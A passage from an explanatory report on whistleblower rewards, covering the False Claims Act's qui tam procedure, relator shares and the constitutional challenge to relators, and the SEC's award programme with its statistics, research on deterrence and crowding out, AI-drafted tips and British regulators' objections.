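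Lawyers from the Justice Department and investigators from the agency that paid the claims then interview the nurse and other witnesses and demand the hospital's records. Sixty days is rarely enough for this, but the department can ask for extensions, usually of six months each. Most suits stay sealed for about two years. The hospital may guess what is happening when it receives the first demand for records, but it does not have to answer the complaint yet.

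The department must then decide whether to take over the case, which lawyers call intervening. It does so in about a quarter of qui tam suits. If it intervenes, it runs the litigation and the nurse has a secondary role; otherwise, she can carry on alone in the government's name. Either way, the court unseals the complaint and the hospital has to respond. In the suits that Dey and her colleagues studied, the litigation after this point took another 1.3 years on average.

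A relator who continues a case alone can still lose it to the government. Brook Jackson worked for about two weeks in 2020 at Ventavia, a company that ran three of the sites where Pfizer tested its Covid-19 vaccine. She told her supervisors that the sites were breaking the trial's rules. Then she told the Food and Drug Administration, and Ventavia fired her the same day. She sued in January 2021, and eventually argued that the government would not have authorised and bought the vaccine if it had known the truth about the data.

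The government declined to take over Jackson's suit but later intervened to ask the court to dismiss it. It argued that her claims were weak, conflicted with public-health policy and would burden several agencies with demands for documents. On 13 November 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal. A relator may bring the suit, but the claims "remain the Government's to control", Judge Don Willett wrote in *United States ex rel. Jackson v. Ventavia Research Group, L.L.C.* (2026). Under *Polansky*, a 2023 Supreme Court decision, judges must grant the government's request to dismiss in all but the most exceptional cases.

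Jackson also lost her claim that Ventavia had retaliated against her. The Act protects employees who try to stop fraud on the government. The law firm Sheppard's *Fifth Circuit* (2026) explains that the court rejected her claim because she had complained about broken trial rules without connecting them to fraud. An employee can therefore report a danger to the right regulator, be fired within hours and have no remedy under this law.

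### What the relator receives

Suppose the nurse's hospital has taken $2 million a year for five years, or $10 million in all. The Act triples this to $30 million. If the government takes over the case, the nurse receives between 15% and 25%, or $4.5 million to $7.5 million. If it declines and she wins alone, she receives between 25% and 30%, or $7.5 million to $9 million. Her exact share depends largely on how much she contributed.

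At the middle of each range, she would receive $6 million with the government's help and $8.25 million without it. Going alone would pay as much on average only if her chance of success were at least 73% of what it would be with the government's help. Her lawyer would also have to fund years of work against a hospital that can afford to wait. Dey and her colleagues note that the government's involvement makes a settlement much more likely, so most relators would do better with the smaller share.

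These figures leave out the penalties, which can be larger than the damages. If the hospital's $10 million came from 10,000 invoices of $1,000 each, even the 1986 minimum penalty of $5,000 per false claim would add $50 million. Inflation adjustments have since more than doubled the penalties per claim.

Penalties made up most of a judgment of about $1.6 billion against Janssen, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson, over how it marketed two HIV drugs. The court tripled the $120 million in damages to $360 million, then added about $1.28 billion in penalties, at $8,000 for each of about 160,000 false claims. The government had declined to take over the case, and the law firm Crowell's *The Eleventh Circuit Overturns The Zafirov Decision On FCA Qui Tam Constitutionality* describes the judgment as the largest ever in such a case. If the judgment survives Janssen's appeal, the relators would share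 at least $400 million.

Most successful cases end in a settlement, and companies usually settle for less than triple damages. The nurse could therefore hope for $4.5 million to $9 million only after a complete victory, and she would owe her lawyer part of any award.

### Suits that come too late

Two rules stop people from claiming a share for information that the government already has. Under the public-disclosure bar, a court must dismiss a suit if its allegations have already appeared in certain public sources, such as a federal report, a congressional hearing or the news media. The suit can continue if the government opposes dismissal or if the relator is an "original source", which broadly means someone whose own knowledge adds something important to the public account.

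Under the first-to-file rule, once one person has sued, no other private person can bring a suit based on the same facts while the first is pending. If a colleague in the billing office files a week before the nurse does, the nurse may receive nothing, even if her evidence is better. The colleague's complaint is sealed, so she could spend a year gathering documents without knowing that someone had already filed.

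The public disclosure bar would cause problems for a researcher who published first, as short sellers do. The researcher would have to show that he was an original source to bring a qui tam suit, and readers could not easily bring one based on his research.

### Record recoveries and how much of the money has arrived

The Justice Department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025* reports the highest annual total in the Act's history, for the year that ended on 30 September 2025. Over $5.3 billion of that total came from qui tam cases, which private citizens file on the government's behalf, and over $5.7 billion concerned health care. Citizens filed 1,297 new qui tam suits, also a record, up from 980 the year before. Settlements and judgments since 1986 exceed $85 billion.

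Part of the record total may never reach the Treasury. The Anti-Fraud Coalition's *Fiscal Year 2025 Numbers at a Glance* notes that the total includes large judgments under appeal, including the one against Janssen. The warning is more convincing because the coalition supports whistleblowers and presumably would have liked to celebrate the number. Without the Janssen judgment, the total is about $5.2 billion.

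The Justice Department counts the Janssen judgment towards its record, but its own lawyers have doubts about it. In August 2025 they told the appeals court that the trial judge had made several errors and that the case needed a fresh look, according to Law360's *Clarissa Zafirov v. Florida Medical Associates, LLC, et al*.

Most of the $5.3 billion also came from suits that relators had filed in earlier years, and many of the 1,297 new complaints will stay sealed for a year or two. Dividing the money by the number of new complaints would therefore not give the value of a typical suit.

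The number of suits is still rising. The National Law Review reports that the department had received more than 780 by just after the middle of fiscal 2026. The department gave that count when it announced an initiative on "data miners", relators who search data for signs of fraud instead of coming across it at work.

### The effect on fraud in Medicare

Recoveries measure the money companies had to give back. If the suits also frighten other companies into billing honestly, the public gains more than the recoveries.

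Jetson Leder-Luis, an economist at Boston University, estimated this gain for Medicare in *Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud?*. He chose successful whistleblower suits that each concerned an identifiable type of billing, and tracked Medicare's spending on that type before and after the suit. One type was the extra payments hospitals could claim for unusually expensive patients. Another was a spinal procedure for which hospitals admitted patients, at a higher price, when many could have gone home the same day.

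Spending on a treatment can fall for reasons unrelated to a lawsuit, so Leder-Luis compared each kind of billing with a synthetic control, a weighted mix of other Medicare spending that had moved in step with it before the suit. He attributed any later gap between the two to the suit. He estimated that cases that settled for about $1.9 billion saved Medicare roughly $19 billion over five years. If relators had received 20% of those settlements, the awards would have cost about $380 million, or 2% of the savings.

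That is a very good return, but Leder-Luis picked large cases that the government and relators had won. A typical qui tam suit recovers nothing and probably deters no one. Medicare also changed some of its payment rules after the abuses came to light. Part of the saving came from those changes, though the suits deserve some credit for it if they prompted the changes. Some of the saving may also come from doctors who stopped giving legitimate care because they feared an investigation.

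His results also can't separate the effect of the reward from the effect of enforcement. If government auditors had found the same frauds without paying a reward, hospitals might have changed their billing just as much. The case for rewards depends on whether the money brings out frauds that would otherwise have stayed hidden. The health-care comparison by Dyck and colleagues suggests that it does, but their comparison rests on seven cases.

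### Larger rewards and the fear of weak suits

Critics of rewards expect them to attract disgruntled employees with poor evidence, whose suits cost them little but cost the companies they accuse a great deal. Most qui tam suits do fail. Fewer than 30% of those for which Dey and her colleagues found court documents ended in a settlement, and the three Harvard accounting professors conclude that most suits lack merit or strong enough evidence. But the failure rate doesn't show whether larger rewards make the problem worse. That requires comparing places where the reward rose with places where it did not.

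Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos had 5,138 qui tam suits from 1994 to 2012, and the United States supplied the comparison. A ruling by a federal appeals court binds the trial courts in its own region but not those elsewhere. They picked three decisions that made suing more lucrative:

- In 1994 the appeals court for the western states limited the government's power to block settlements in cases it had declined, which gave relators more to bargain with.
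- In 2002 an appeals court in the Midwest ruled that damages could exceed the amount in the original complaint.
- In 2007 a court in Illinois allowed penalties far larger than the damages in a case against Amerigroup, a health insurer.

They then compared how suits changed in the affected courts with how they changed elsewhere over the same period, a method called difference-in-differences. This removes the effects of national trends and lasting differences between courts, as long as the two groups would have moved in parallel without the decisions. The researchers checked the years before each decision and found no significant divergence.

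After the decisions, the affected courts received 6.9% more suits. An average court received fewer than three suits a year, so this amounts to only about one extra suit every five years. The government's investigations lasted 36.5% longer, which the researchers read as a sign that the new information deserved more attention. The share of suits that the government took over rose by 3.2 percentage points, and the share that settled rose by 3 points.

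The results are evidence against the fear that extra money mainly attracts weak cases, but they are weaker evidence that it attracts better ones. A company that faces larger damages has more reason to settle, whatever the merits. The researchers acknowledge that the 1994 decision also gave the government a reason to take over more cases, because that was now the surest way to stop relators and companies from making deals at its expense. Both outcomes could therefore improve without any change in the quality of the complaints.

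About 18.5% of suits in the sample settled. If 100 suits become 106.9 and the settlement rate rises to 21.5%, the number of settlements rises from 18.5 to about 23. For the 6.9 extra suits to account for all the extra settlements, roughly two-thirds of them would have to settle, which is hard to believe. Suits that relators would have filed anyway must also have become more likely to settle.

The researchers describe the Illinois decision as a ruling by the regional appeals court, but the decision they cite came from a trial court, whose rulings do not bind other courts. Amerigroup appealed and then settled in 2008. The case was famous among lawyers and may still have encouraged relators, but it is a poorer test than the other two.

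A related complaint is that a large reward tempts employees to go straight to the government when the company could have fixed the problem quietly. Dey and her colleagues answer this complaint more convincingly. When rewards rose, the share of employees' suits in which the relator had first complained inside the company did not fall, and the study's margin of error rules out a drop of more than about 1.5 percentage points. But nobody can count the problems that companies did fix quietly, because those never became suits.

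### The temptation to wait

Another problem with a percentage reward is that it grows while the fraud continues, so the relator can gain by waiting to sue. The nurse's hospital takes $2 million a year. If she sues after five years and receives 20% of triple damages, she gets $6 million. If she waits another year, she gets $7.2 million. Interest aside, she can expect to gain by waiting unless the chance of losing her claim during that year is more than one in six.

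The temptation to wait is even stronger early in a fraud, when a report would save the government the most money. After one year her award would be $1.2 million, and a second year would double it, so she could accept up to a one-in-two chance of losing it by waiting.

The first-to-file rule and the public-disclosure bar discourage delay, because the nurse could lose her claim at any time if a colleague sues first or a journalist reports the fraud. That threat is weak in a small office where she alone knows about the fraud. The time limit for suing, normally six years, eventually removes the benefit of waiting, because each further year of delay adds a new year of false claims but puts an old one out of reach. A relator who planned the fraud can also lose part of the award, but one who merely watched it usually does not.

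How often relators wait on purpose is unclear, because Dey and her colleagues know when people sued but not when they first understood what was happening. They cite a small study by Kesselheim, Studdert and Mello of relators in drug-company cases, which found that nearly all the insiders had first tried to fix the problem internally and that few had set out to sue. People who have collected an award have good reason to remember it that way. Still, many relators warned their bosses about the fraud, which would have been foolish if they wanted it to grow.

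### What happens to relators afterwards

Of the employees in Dey and her colleagues' sample, 897 had complained inside the company before they sued. In their court papers, they said that the company ignored the problem in 60% of cases, tried to cover it up in 10% and opened an investigation in 6%. They also said that it fired them in 37% of cases, harassed them in 16% and left them alone in 20%. Their lawyers wrote these papers for use against the companies, so the papers probably make the companies look worse than they were.

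The researchers used a professional networking site to trace the later careers of 89 relators from listed companies. They took 1.1 years on average to start their next job, and those below management took 1.4 years. The next job was at least as good as the old one for 52% and worse for 10%, while 21% became self-employed. After about eight years, 58% had a job at least as good as the one they had lost. None of the six senior managers found an equal or better job at first, though six is too few to support a conclusion.

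These outcomes are much better than those Dyck and colleagues found for employees, most of whom lost their jobs or responsibilities. Timing explains part of the difference, because a person can lose a job and find an equally good one a year later. The choice of people may also contribute, because somebody whose career never recovered has less reason to keep a profile on a networking site.

For 86 of the 89, the researchers found a colleague of similar age who had held a similar job, and they searched public records on both. The relators' income was 7.3% to 8.6% lower than it would otherwise have been, or about $5,500 to $6,500 a year, and the gap was still there after ten years. In the first year, relators were also more likely to have a court judgment or a lien (a creditor's legal claim on property) against them. They were no more likely than their colleagues to go bankrupt, divorce or break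 the law.

However, the researchers had no data on anyone's pay. They used the median income of each person's neighbourhood, so they found only that relators moved to poorer areas. Someone who goes a year without a salary but keeps the same house would show no loss by this measure. Public records also don't cover depression or anxiety.

Dey and her colleagues estimate an expected award of about $140,000 and conclude that it seems to compensate relators for this loss. They multiply an 18.5% chance of a settlement by an average settlement of $3.8 million and a 20% share. But losing $6,500 a year for ten years comes to $65,000. If the 1.1 years without work cost another $82,500, based on the average income of $75,000, the total loss is $147,500. On these numbers, the average relator waits four years for the money and roughly breaks even before paying a lawyer.

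The $140,000 figure is uncertain. In the suits for which the researchers had court documents, about a quarter of employees' cases settled, for an average of around $15 million. The same multiplication with those numbers would give $750,000. A few large awards raise both averages. At least 70% of relators receive nothing and still bear the loss of income.

### The dispute over whether relators may sue at all

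All of this depends on a private person's right to sue in the government's name, which several federal judges now doubt. The leading case began in 2019, when Clarissa Zafirov, a family doctor in Florida, sued her employer and related companies for allegedly giving Medicare false diagnoses that made patients look sicker and increased payments. The government declined to take over the case, and she litigated without it for five more years, according to the National Law Review's *Qui Tam Survives* (2026).

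In September 2024 Judge Kathryn Kimball Mizelle dismissed the case, ruling that Zafirov had acted as an officer of the United States without being appointed as one. The US Constitution says that such officers must be appointed by the president or, in some cases, by a court or the head of a department. Under Supreme Court precedent, an officer is someone who exercises significant government authority and holds a continuing position created by law. Mizelle decided that Zafirov met both tests because she had used the government's power to punish fraud and held what the judge called the "office of relator".

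Before Mizelle's ruling, a panel of the Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, had also ruled against relators. In 1999 it found qui tam suits unconstitutional where the government had declined to take over, though on different grounds from Mizelle's. The full court reversed that decision in 2001. In its appeal of Mizelle's ruling, the Justice Department (2025) argued that the ruling conflicted with the opinions of four appeals courts. Defendants around the country quickly copied Mizelle's reasoning, but no other judge accepted it, though Mizelle applied it again in a second case.

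The Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit, which covers Florida, Georgia and Alabama, reversed her on 1 September 2026. Judge Branch's opinion in *United States v. Florida Medical Associates, LLC* (2026) rests on the single point that relators do not hold a continuing position. A relator's role lasts for one case. She draws no salary, receives one payment if she wins, and faces no punishment if she gives up. Nobody can replace her, and if she dies, her estate carries on the claim. Branch compared relators to a surgeon who examined pension applicants for a fee and a merchant who valued imported goods at the request of customs officials. The Supreme Court had decided in the nineteenth century that neither was an officer.

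The most difficult precedent for Branch was *Morrison v. Olson* (1988). In that case, the Supreme Court treated an independent counsel, a prosecutor appointed to investigate high officials, as an officer even though the job was temporary and had a single purpose. Branch answered that an independent counsel was paid with public money and that a successor took over the work if the counsel resigned. These differences are real, but they concern the form of the job, and opponents of qui tam suits care more about the power that comes with it.

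Branch did not decide whether relators exercise significant authority. She sent two other objections back to Mizelle's court. Article II of the Constitution gives executive power to the president, and the defendants say that Congress cannot give part of it to private citizens. Article II also requires the president to take care that the laws are faithfully executed, which they say he cannot do if he has too little control over the people enforcing them. Branch's reasoning may even help the defendants, because it is harder to explain why a relator may enforce federal law if she holds no office, draws no salary and can walk away when she likes.

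Defenders reply that the earliest Congresses passed similar laws and that the government can take over a relator's case or end it. Jackson's suit against Pfizer and Ventavia illustrates that control. Willett, who wrote the decision that ended the suit, still doubted in a separate opinion whether Congress can "deputize private citizens" this way, according to the blog post *Suing the Government in the Government’s Name* (2026). Two of his Fifth Circuit colleagues had voiced similar doubts in 2025, despite the full court's 2001 decision.

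Other courts have been slow to take up the question. The Sixth Circuit refused to reopen it in January 2026. Cleary Gottlieb's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Constitutionality of FCA’s Qui Tam Provisions* (2026) reports that the Third Circuit heard Janssen's challenge in March but then referred the case to mediation, so it may never rule. Minsky's *11th Circ. Revives Fla. Small Biz Qui Tam After Key Ruling* (2026) reports that on 12 November the Eleventh Circuit sent a second case back to a lower court because of its Zafirov decision. The case involved a construction company accused of cheating a programme for disadvantaged small businesses.

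Three Supreme Court justices, Clarence Thomas, Brett Kavanaugh and Amy Coney Barrett, have said that the Court should consider the issue in a suitable case. The Court needs four votes to accept a case. It turned down a petition on the question before the Zafirov reversal, according to *Tick Tock*, by the law firm Holland & Knight.

The rewards could continue even after a decision against relators. Mizelle's ruling concerned suits that the government had declined to take over, and Congress could still let the government pay a share to people whose cases it does take over. Relators would lose the right to pursue the declined cases themselves, and the government would decide which frauds to pursue.

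## How the SEC pays for tips about securities fraud

Under the SEC's award programme, the government decides whether to pursue a case. Someone who knows about a securities fraud can report it to the SEC, but the programme gives them no lawsuit to pursue if the SEC does nothing. However, the informant avoids years of litigation and can stay anonymous. Unlike the False Claims Act, the programme also covers frauds that harm only private investors.

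Congress created the programme in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, after Bernard Madoff confessed to running a Ponzi scheme, which uses later investors' deposits to pay earlier investors their supposed returns. Harry Markopolos, who had worked for a competing investment firm in Boston, had been telling the SEC since 2000 that Madoff's results were mathematically implausible. He had no inside access and received no reward. The SEC's reward scheme at the time covered only tips about insider trading. The agency's inspector general found in 2010 that this scheme had paid five people a total of less than $160,000 in about twenty years.

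### From tip to payment

Suppose an accountant at a listed software company sees managers recording sales before customers have signed. She fills in the SEC's online tip form and declares, under penalty of perjury, that her information is true to the best of her knowledge.

The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) gives the reasons it refuses awards, and the accountant has to avoid all of them. Her tip must be voluntary, meaning she sends it before the SEC or certain other authorities ask her about the matter. It must also be original, which means that she knows it first-hand or has worked it out herself, and that the SEC does not already have it from someone else. She must send it to the SEC, because telling only her employer or a newspaper earns nothing. Finally, the enforcement staff must use it, so she receives nothing if they build the case entirely on other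 people's evidence, even if her tip was accurate.

A whistleblower may complain inside the company first. If she then goes to the SEC within 120 days, it treats her tip as if it had arrived on the day of the internal complaint, so a colleague who reports in the meantime doesn't get ahead of her. Directors, compliance officers and auditors, whose job is to deal with such problems, generally cannot claim a reward for what they learn in those roles. There are exceptions, for instance if 120 days have passed since they raised the matter internally.

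The SEC investigates in private and may tell a whistleblower very little for years. If the case ends in sanctions of more than $1 million, the SEC posts a notice on its website, and she has 90 days to claim an award. Staff send her a preliminary decision, which she can contest, and the commissioners make the final one. If they refuse her an award, she can appeal to a federal court. She can't appeal the percentage they award if it is between 10% and 30%.

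The $1 million threshold applies to the sanctions ordered, but the award is a percentage of the money collected. If a court orders the software company to pay $20 million and the SEC collects $12 million, the award is between $1.2 million and $3.6 million. If the order is for $900,000, she gets nothing, even if the company pays in full. Several informants in the same case share a single award of 10% to 30%.

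The payment comes from the Investor Protection Fund, which Congress set up for this purpose. The SEC finances the fund entirely from sanctions that wrongdoers pay, so awards do not reduce what harmed investors recover. The fund's balance fell from $361.8 million to $318.5 million during fiscal 2025, which ended on 30 September 2025. The fund paid informants $170.2 million that year, nearly three times what the SEC newly awarded, because much of the money was for earlier awards.

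### How the SEC sets the percentage

Until 2020 the SEC chose a percentage between 10% and 30% for every award. The SEC's *Whistleblower Program Rules* (2020) introduced a presumption in favour of the full 30% when the SEC expects the largest possible award to be $5 million or less, which means collections of up to about $16.7 million. The presumption does not apply if the informant took part in the wrongdoing, delayed unreasonably or interfered with the company's internal reporting system. The SEC can also depart from it if the informant gave little help or paying the maximum would be against the public interest.

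The accountant would probably receive the full $3.6 million, because $12 million is below the limit. Above the limit, a larger recovery can bring a smaller award. If the SEC collected $16 million, she could expect $4.8 million. If it collected $20 million, the presumption would no longer apply and the award could range from $2 million to $6 million.

In these larger cases, the most important factor in the size of an award is often how significant the information was. Informants can also earn more if they explain complicated transactions, point staff to witnesses and documents, report a fraud that is still taking investors' money, or use the company's own reporting channels first. In fiscal 2025 the SEC reduced eight awards because the informant had waited too long and four because the informant had taken part in the misconduct or gained from it. It reduced none for interference with internal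 reporting.

Because the SEC penalizes delay, whistleblowers have less reason to wait before reporting than relators do under the False Claims Act. Under a 2022 amendment, the SEC may consider an award's dollar size only to increase the award, not to reduce it.

### Anonymous informants and outsiders

An informant who wants to stay anonymous must hire a lawyer to file the tip and later the claim. Informants must reveal their identity to the SEC before it pays them, but the SEC does not publish their names and usually blacks out the company's name too. This protects informants but makes the programme hard for outsiders to judge, because readers of an award order often can't tell which fraud the tip exposed.

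Alexander Platt, the law professor who added up the SEC's payments to short sellers and other outsiders, obtained some of the missing information through freedom-of-information requests. In *The Whistleblower Industrial Complex* (2023), he reported that a disproportionate share of the money had gone to clients of a small number of well-connected lawyers, including former SEC officials. These lawyers may simply choose and present cases better. If so, the SEC depends on private law firms to sort its tips, and those firms have little reason to take a case that matters to the public but is unlikely to pay.

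Outsiders can qualify through "independent analysis", even if they work entirely from public information, provided they tell the SEC something it could not easily have seen for itself. Under the SEC's 2020 guidance, the analysis should draw on several sources, including some that take expertise, unusual effort or substantial expense to find and use. Together, the sources must strongly suggest a violation that the SEC could not reasonably have inferred from any one of them. Forwarding a newspaper article is not enough. Markopolos's analysis probably would have qualified, because he combined Madoff's reported returns with options market data to show that the claimed strategy could not have produced them.

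Short sellers can also receive SEC awards for their research. In 2011, Carson Block's firm Muddy Waters published a report against Focus Media, a Chinese advertising company. Focus Media and its chief executive later paid more than $55 million to settle with the SEC. According to press reports, Block received about $14 million, roughly a quarter of the sanction, on top of any profit from shorting the shares.

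A short seller who publishes his research may still qualify for an award. The rules exclude information taken from the news media unless the informant was its source, so he can submit his own published report. But if SEC staff read the report and question him about it before he has filed a tip, his information may no longer count as voluntary. The safest course is to file on or before the day of publication, which takes almost no extra work once the research is done.

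### The record since 2023

The table combines figures from the National Law Review's *2026 SEC Enforcement Results* (2026) and *Fewer Cases, Sharper Focus* (2026) with the SEC's count of recipients for 2023. The SEC's fiscal year ends on 30 September.

| Fiscal year | Tips | Total awards | Recipients | Monetary relief ordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 18,000 | about $600 million | 68 | $4.9 billion |
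| 2024 | 24,000 | $255 million | 47 | $8.2 billion |
| 2025 | 27,000 | about $60 million | 48 | $17.9 billion |
| 2026 | 26,000 | more than $158 million | 65 | $1.095 billion |

A few very large awards account for most of the change in yearly totals. One informant received $279 million in fiscal 2023. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024) lists an award of about $98 million split between two people, leaving about $157 million for the other 45 recipients. In fiscal 2026, according to Legal 500's *SEC Whistleblower Awards Are Rebounding* (2026), one person received more than $50 million in April and another received about $20 million in June. The remaining 63 recipients averaged about $1.4 million each.

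Fiscal 2025 was also a poor year for claimants by other measures. The SEC refused awards to 275 people. Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Annual Report Confirms Decline in Whistleblower Award Payments* calculates that about 15.6% of final decisions granted an award, down from 34.5% the year before. The SEC issued 198 preliminary decisions through a shortened procedure that year, so part of the fall may come from rejecting hopeless claims faster. Weak claims would then make up a larger share of final decisions, even if the SEC treated strong claims the same as before.

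In the first quarter of fiscal 2026, the SEC denied all 24 claims it decided, according to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026*. By August it had granted more than $88 million to 25 people, according to Wang (2026), *SEC Whistleblower Awards in FY 2026 Reach Historic Low in Average Size*. Those figures average about $3.5 million a person, well above the $1.25 million of fiscal 2025, although the title describes the 2026 average as a historic low. Another 40 people received about $70 million by the end of September.

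In *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026*, Smoak (2026) calls the SEC "more stingy" than it used to be, although she thinks it strongly supports the programme. She writes for a law firm that represents whistleblowers, and such firms have an interest both in complaining about small awards and in telling potential clients that the programme works. The total awarded was well below that of 2024, but the number of recipients was the highest since 2023.

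The awards of fiscal 2026 equal about 14% of the $1.095 billion in relief that the SEC obtained that year, but this is not the share that informants receive, because most awards concern sanctions from earlier years and many sanctions involve no informant. The relief figures are also hard to compare with one another. Legal 500's *SEC Enforcement 2026 Year In Review* (2026) puts the 2026 total at about $860 million after excluding money that a court treated as already paid through another case. The SEC's own adjustment reduces the 2025 total from $17.9 billion to $2.7 billion. On the adjusted figures, relief fell by about two-thirds from 2025 to 2026, while awards more than doubled.

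### Tips written with AI

The SEC received about 27,000 tips in fiscal 2025, but two people sent about 12,000 of them. The same two had sent more than 14,000 the year before. Tips from everyone else rose by half, from about 10,000 in 2024 to about 15,000 in 2025, while the total rose by an eighth.

Whistleblower attorneys attribute part of the increase to AI, according to a Law360 report on the 2026 awards (Jarvis, 2026). They say it is producing a surge of tips, some of which may eventually lead to "compelling" cases. The same seems to be happening elsewhere. *With Data And AI, Whistleblowers Set Off An FCA Tidal Wave* (Bantz, 2026) describes people using AI to search public data for possible False Claims Act suits. *Understanding Risks Of Employees' AI-Drafted Complaints* (Foxwell, 2026) reports that workplace investigators increasingly receive complaints that employees have drafted with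 AI.

The SEC received about 1,000 fewer tips in 2026 than the year before, so its total does not show a surge. But if the two prolific senders sent far fewer tips, the total could have fallen even as other people sent thousands more. Clients also bring lawyers many tips that the lawyers decline to file. The lawyers' claim is plausible, but the published numbers neither confirm nor refute it.

AI makes a tip easier to write but not necessarily easier to check. It lowers the informant's cost in the expected-gain formula, so even a very small chance of an award can justify filing. If a tip takes ten minutes to generate and three hours to assess, the SEC does nearly all the work on a bad one. The SEC can permanently bar anyone who makes three or more frivolous claims for an award, and it barred five people in fiscal 2025. But that rule applies to award claims, which come at the end of a case,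 so it does little about someone who sends thousands of tips and never claims an award.

Good AI-assisted tips raise a different problem, because outsiders earn awards for finding what the SEC could not easily find itself. The SEC (2026) now has an Office of Super Intelligence and Analytics that looks for anomalies and reviews documents with similar tools. If any competent person with an AI model can find a suspicious pattern in public filings, outsiders will find it harder to argue that the SEC could not have found it too, though an employee with internal emails does not have this problem.

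### Whether the programme deters misreporting

Awards show that some informants helped the SEC, but not that companies behave better because the SEC might pay informants. Dodd-Frank applied to all listed companies at once and arrived just after a financial crisis, so simply comparing fraud before and after 2010 would reveal little about the program's effect.

*Did the Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?* (2022), by Philip Berger and Heemin Lee, compares companies where the federal reward was new with companies whose employees might already have been able to seek a reward under state law. Several states have their own versions of the False Claims Act, which might have covered an employee who exposed false accounts at a company if a state pension fund owned shares in it. Dodd-Frank therefore changed less for those companies. The likelihood of accounting fraud fell by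 12% to 22% at the companies where the reward was new, relative to the others, depending on the measure.

That is a substantial effect, but the estimate depends on how similar the two groups were. Pension funds do not choose their investments at random, and the companies they own may have recovered differently from others after the crisis. Researchers also cannot count undiscovered frauds, so they rely on known cases or warning signs in the accounts. If the programme also helped the SEC catch a larger share of frauds, known cases would fall by less than actual fraud and the estimate would be too low.

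Christine Wiedman and Chunmei Zhu's *Do the SEC Whistleblower Provisions of Dodd-Frank Deter Aggressive Financial Reporting?* (2023) studied companies that had lobbied against the SEC's whistleblower rules, reasoning that they had the most to fear from the rules. It measured abnormal accruals, the part of profit that comes from accounting estimates rather than cash and that business conditions don't explain. These fell at the lobbying companies compared with others. Accruals are only a rough indicator of aggressive reporting, since honest managers also make unusual estimates. A company may also lobby against a rule because it is expensive to follow.

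The two results agree even though they come from different comparisons, which makes it more likely that the programme deters some misreporting. Neither isolates the effect of the rewards, because Dodd-Frank also strengthened protection against retaliation and created an office to receive tips, and either change could have made managers more careful. The False Claims Act research by Dey and colleagues comes closer because it compares larger rewards with smaller ones, but it concerns a different law.

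Tips also appear to help once an investigation begins. In *Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions* (2018), Andrew Call, Gerald Martin, Nathan Sharp and Jaron Wilde compared false accounting cases with and without an employee whistleblower. Cases with a whistleblower started sooner and ended in larger penalties and longer prison sentences. However, employees may be more likely to report the worst frauds, which would attract heavier penalties anyway. Most of the cases also date from before the award programme, so they provide little evidence on whether awards produce more tips.

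### Whether money crowds out conscience

Psychologists have long warned that paying people to do something can weaken the moral reasons they already had for doing it. This effect, called crowding out, is an exception to economists' usual expectation that people do more of something when it pays. An employee who would have reported a fraud because it was wrong may start to treat the decision as a financial one and decide that the pay is too low.

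A field experiment shows the pattern outside whistleblowing. For *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All* (2000), Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini sent pairs of Israeli high-school students door to door to collect for charity. Unpaid pairs raised about 239 shekels on average. Pairs promised 1% of what they raised, paid by the researchers rather than out of the donations, averaged 154 shekels. Pairs promised 10% averaged 219 shekels, still less than the unpaid pairs.

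In *The Incentives Matrix* (2010), Yuval Feldman and Orly Lobel described illegal conduct at a company to more than 2,000 employees and asked what they would do. They varied the legal rules that applied, including protection, a duty to report, fines for silence and rewards of different sizes. When respondents found the conduct deeply offensive, a reward added little, and a small one could make them less willing to report. Rewards mattered more when the misconduct seemed less serious. Respondents also expected money to influence other people more than themselves.

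People are not very good at predicting what they would do about fraud at work, and saying that money would make no difference makes them look good. In *Motivating Whistleblowers* (2020), Jeffrey Butler, Danila Serra and Giancarlo Spagnolo therefore had participants make decisions for real money in a laboratory. Some played managers, who could break a rule to enrich their firm at the expense of participants representing the public. Those playing employees could report the manager at a cost to themselves. The researchers varied whether reporting earned a reward and whether the public could express approval or disapproval of the person who reported.

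Rewards substantially increased reporting and did not noticeably weaken the effect of social approval. The prospect of public judgment encouraged reporting when the public understood the harm and discouraged it when the public did not. An informant whose discovery is hard to explain may therefore need money more than one who exposes an obvious theft.

*Hijacking the Moral Imperative* (2017), by Leslie Berger, Stephen Perreault and James Wainberg, is the experiment that best fits the SEC's rules. It tested a programme that, like the SEC's, pays only for frauds above a minimum size. When participants thought the fraud would probably not qualify, the reward could make them less inclined to report it than they would have been without one. The $1 million threshold may therefore discourage some of the people it excludes, though this study, too, measured stated intentions rather than actual reporting.

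A typical tip has a poor chance of earning anything. In fiscal 2025 the SEC granted awards to 48 people and received about 15,000 tips, not counting those from the two prolific senders. That is roughly one award for every 300 tips, or an average of $4,000 per tip, although the awards and the tips concern different years. But informants see headlines about $50 million rather than an offer of $4,000, and a small chance of a fortune may not affect conscience the way a certain but insultingly small payment does. This is a guess, because no experiment can offer anyone $50 million or put a real career at risk.

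Together, the experiments support paying generously and predictably. They provide little evidence that large rewards generally reduce reporting, but small or unlikely rewards might do harm.

### The British case against rewards

British financial regulators considered a scheme like the SEC's and rejected it. After the financial crisis, a parliamentary commission on banking standards asked them to look at how such schemes had worked in the United States. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, visited US agencies and replied in a July 2014 note, *Financial Incentives for Whistleblowers*.

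The regulators said they had found no empirical evidence that American rewards increased the number or quality of reports. Rewards would benefit only the few people whose information led to a large fine and would do nothing to protect the rest. A scheme would be costly to administer and would generate substantial legal fees. The regulators also worried that money could tempt people to make malicious reports, entrap colleagues or let a fraud grow before reporting it. Defence lawyers could tell a court that a paid witness had a reason to lie. Employees might also bypass their firms' internal channels, which the regulators were trying to improve.

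The claim about evidence was defensible in 2014, when the SEC's programme was about three years old and had paid few awards, but it is weaker now. Since then, Dey and colleagues have found no drop in internal complaints when False Claims Act rewards rose, and the deterrence studies have been published. The objection about delay is sound, but a scheme can reduce awards to people who report late, as the SEC does. The objection about witnesses matters less when an informant leads investigators to documents that are sufficient evidence on their own, and more when the case depends on the informant's word.

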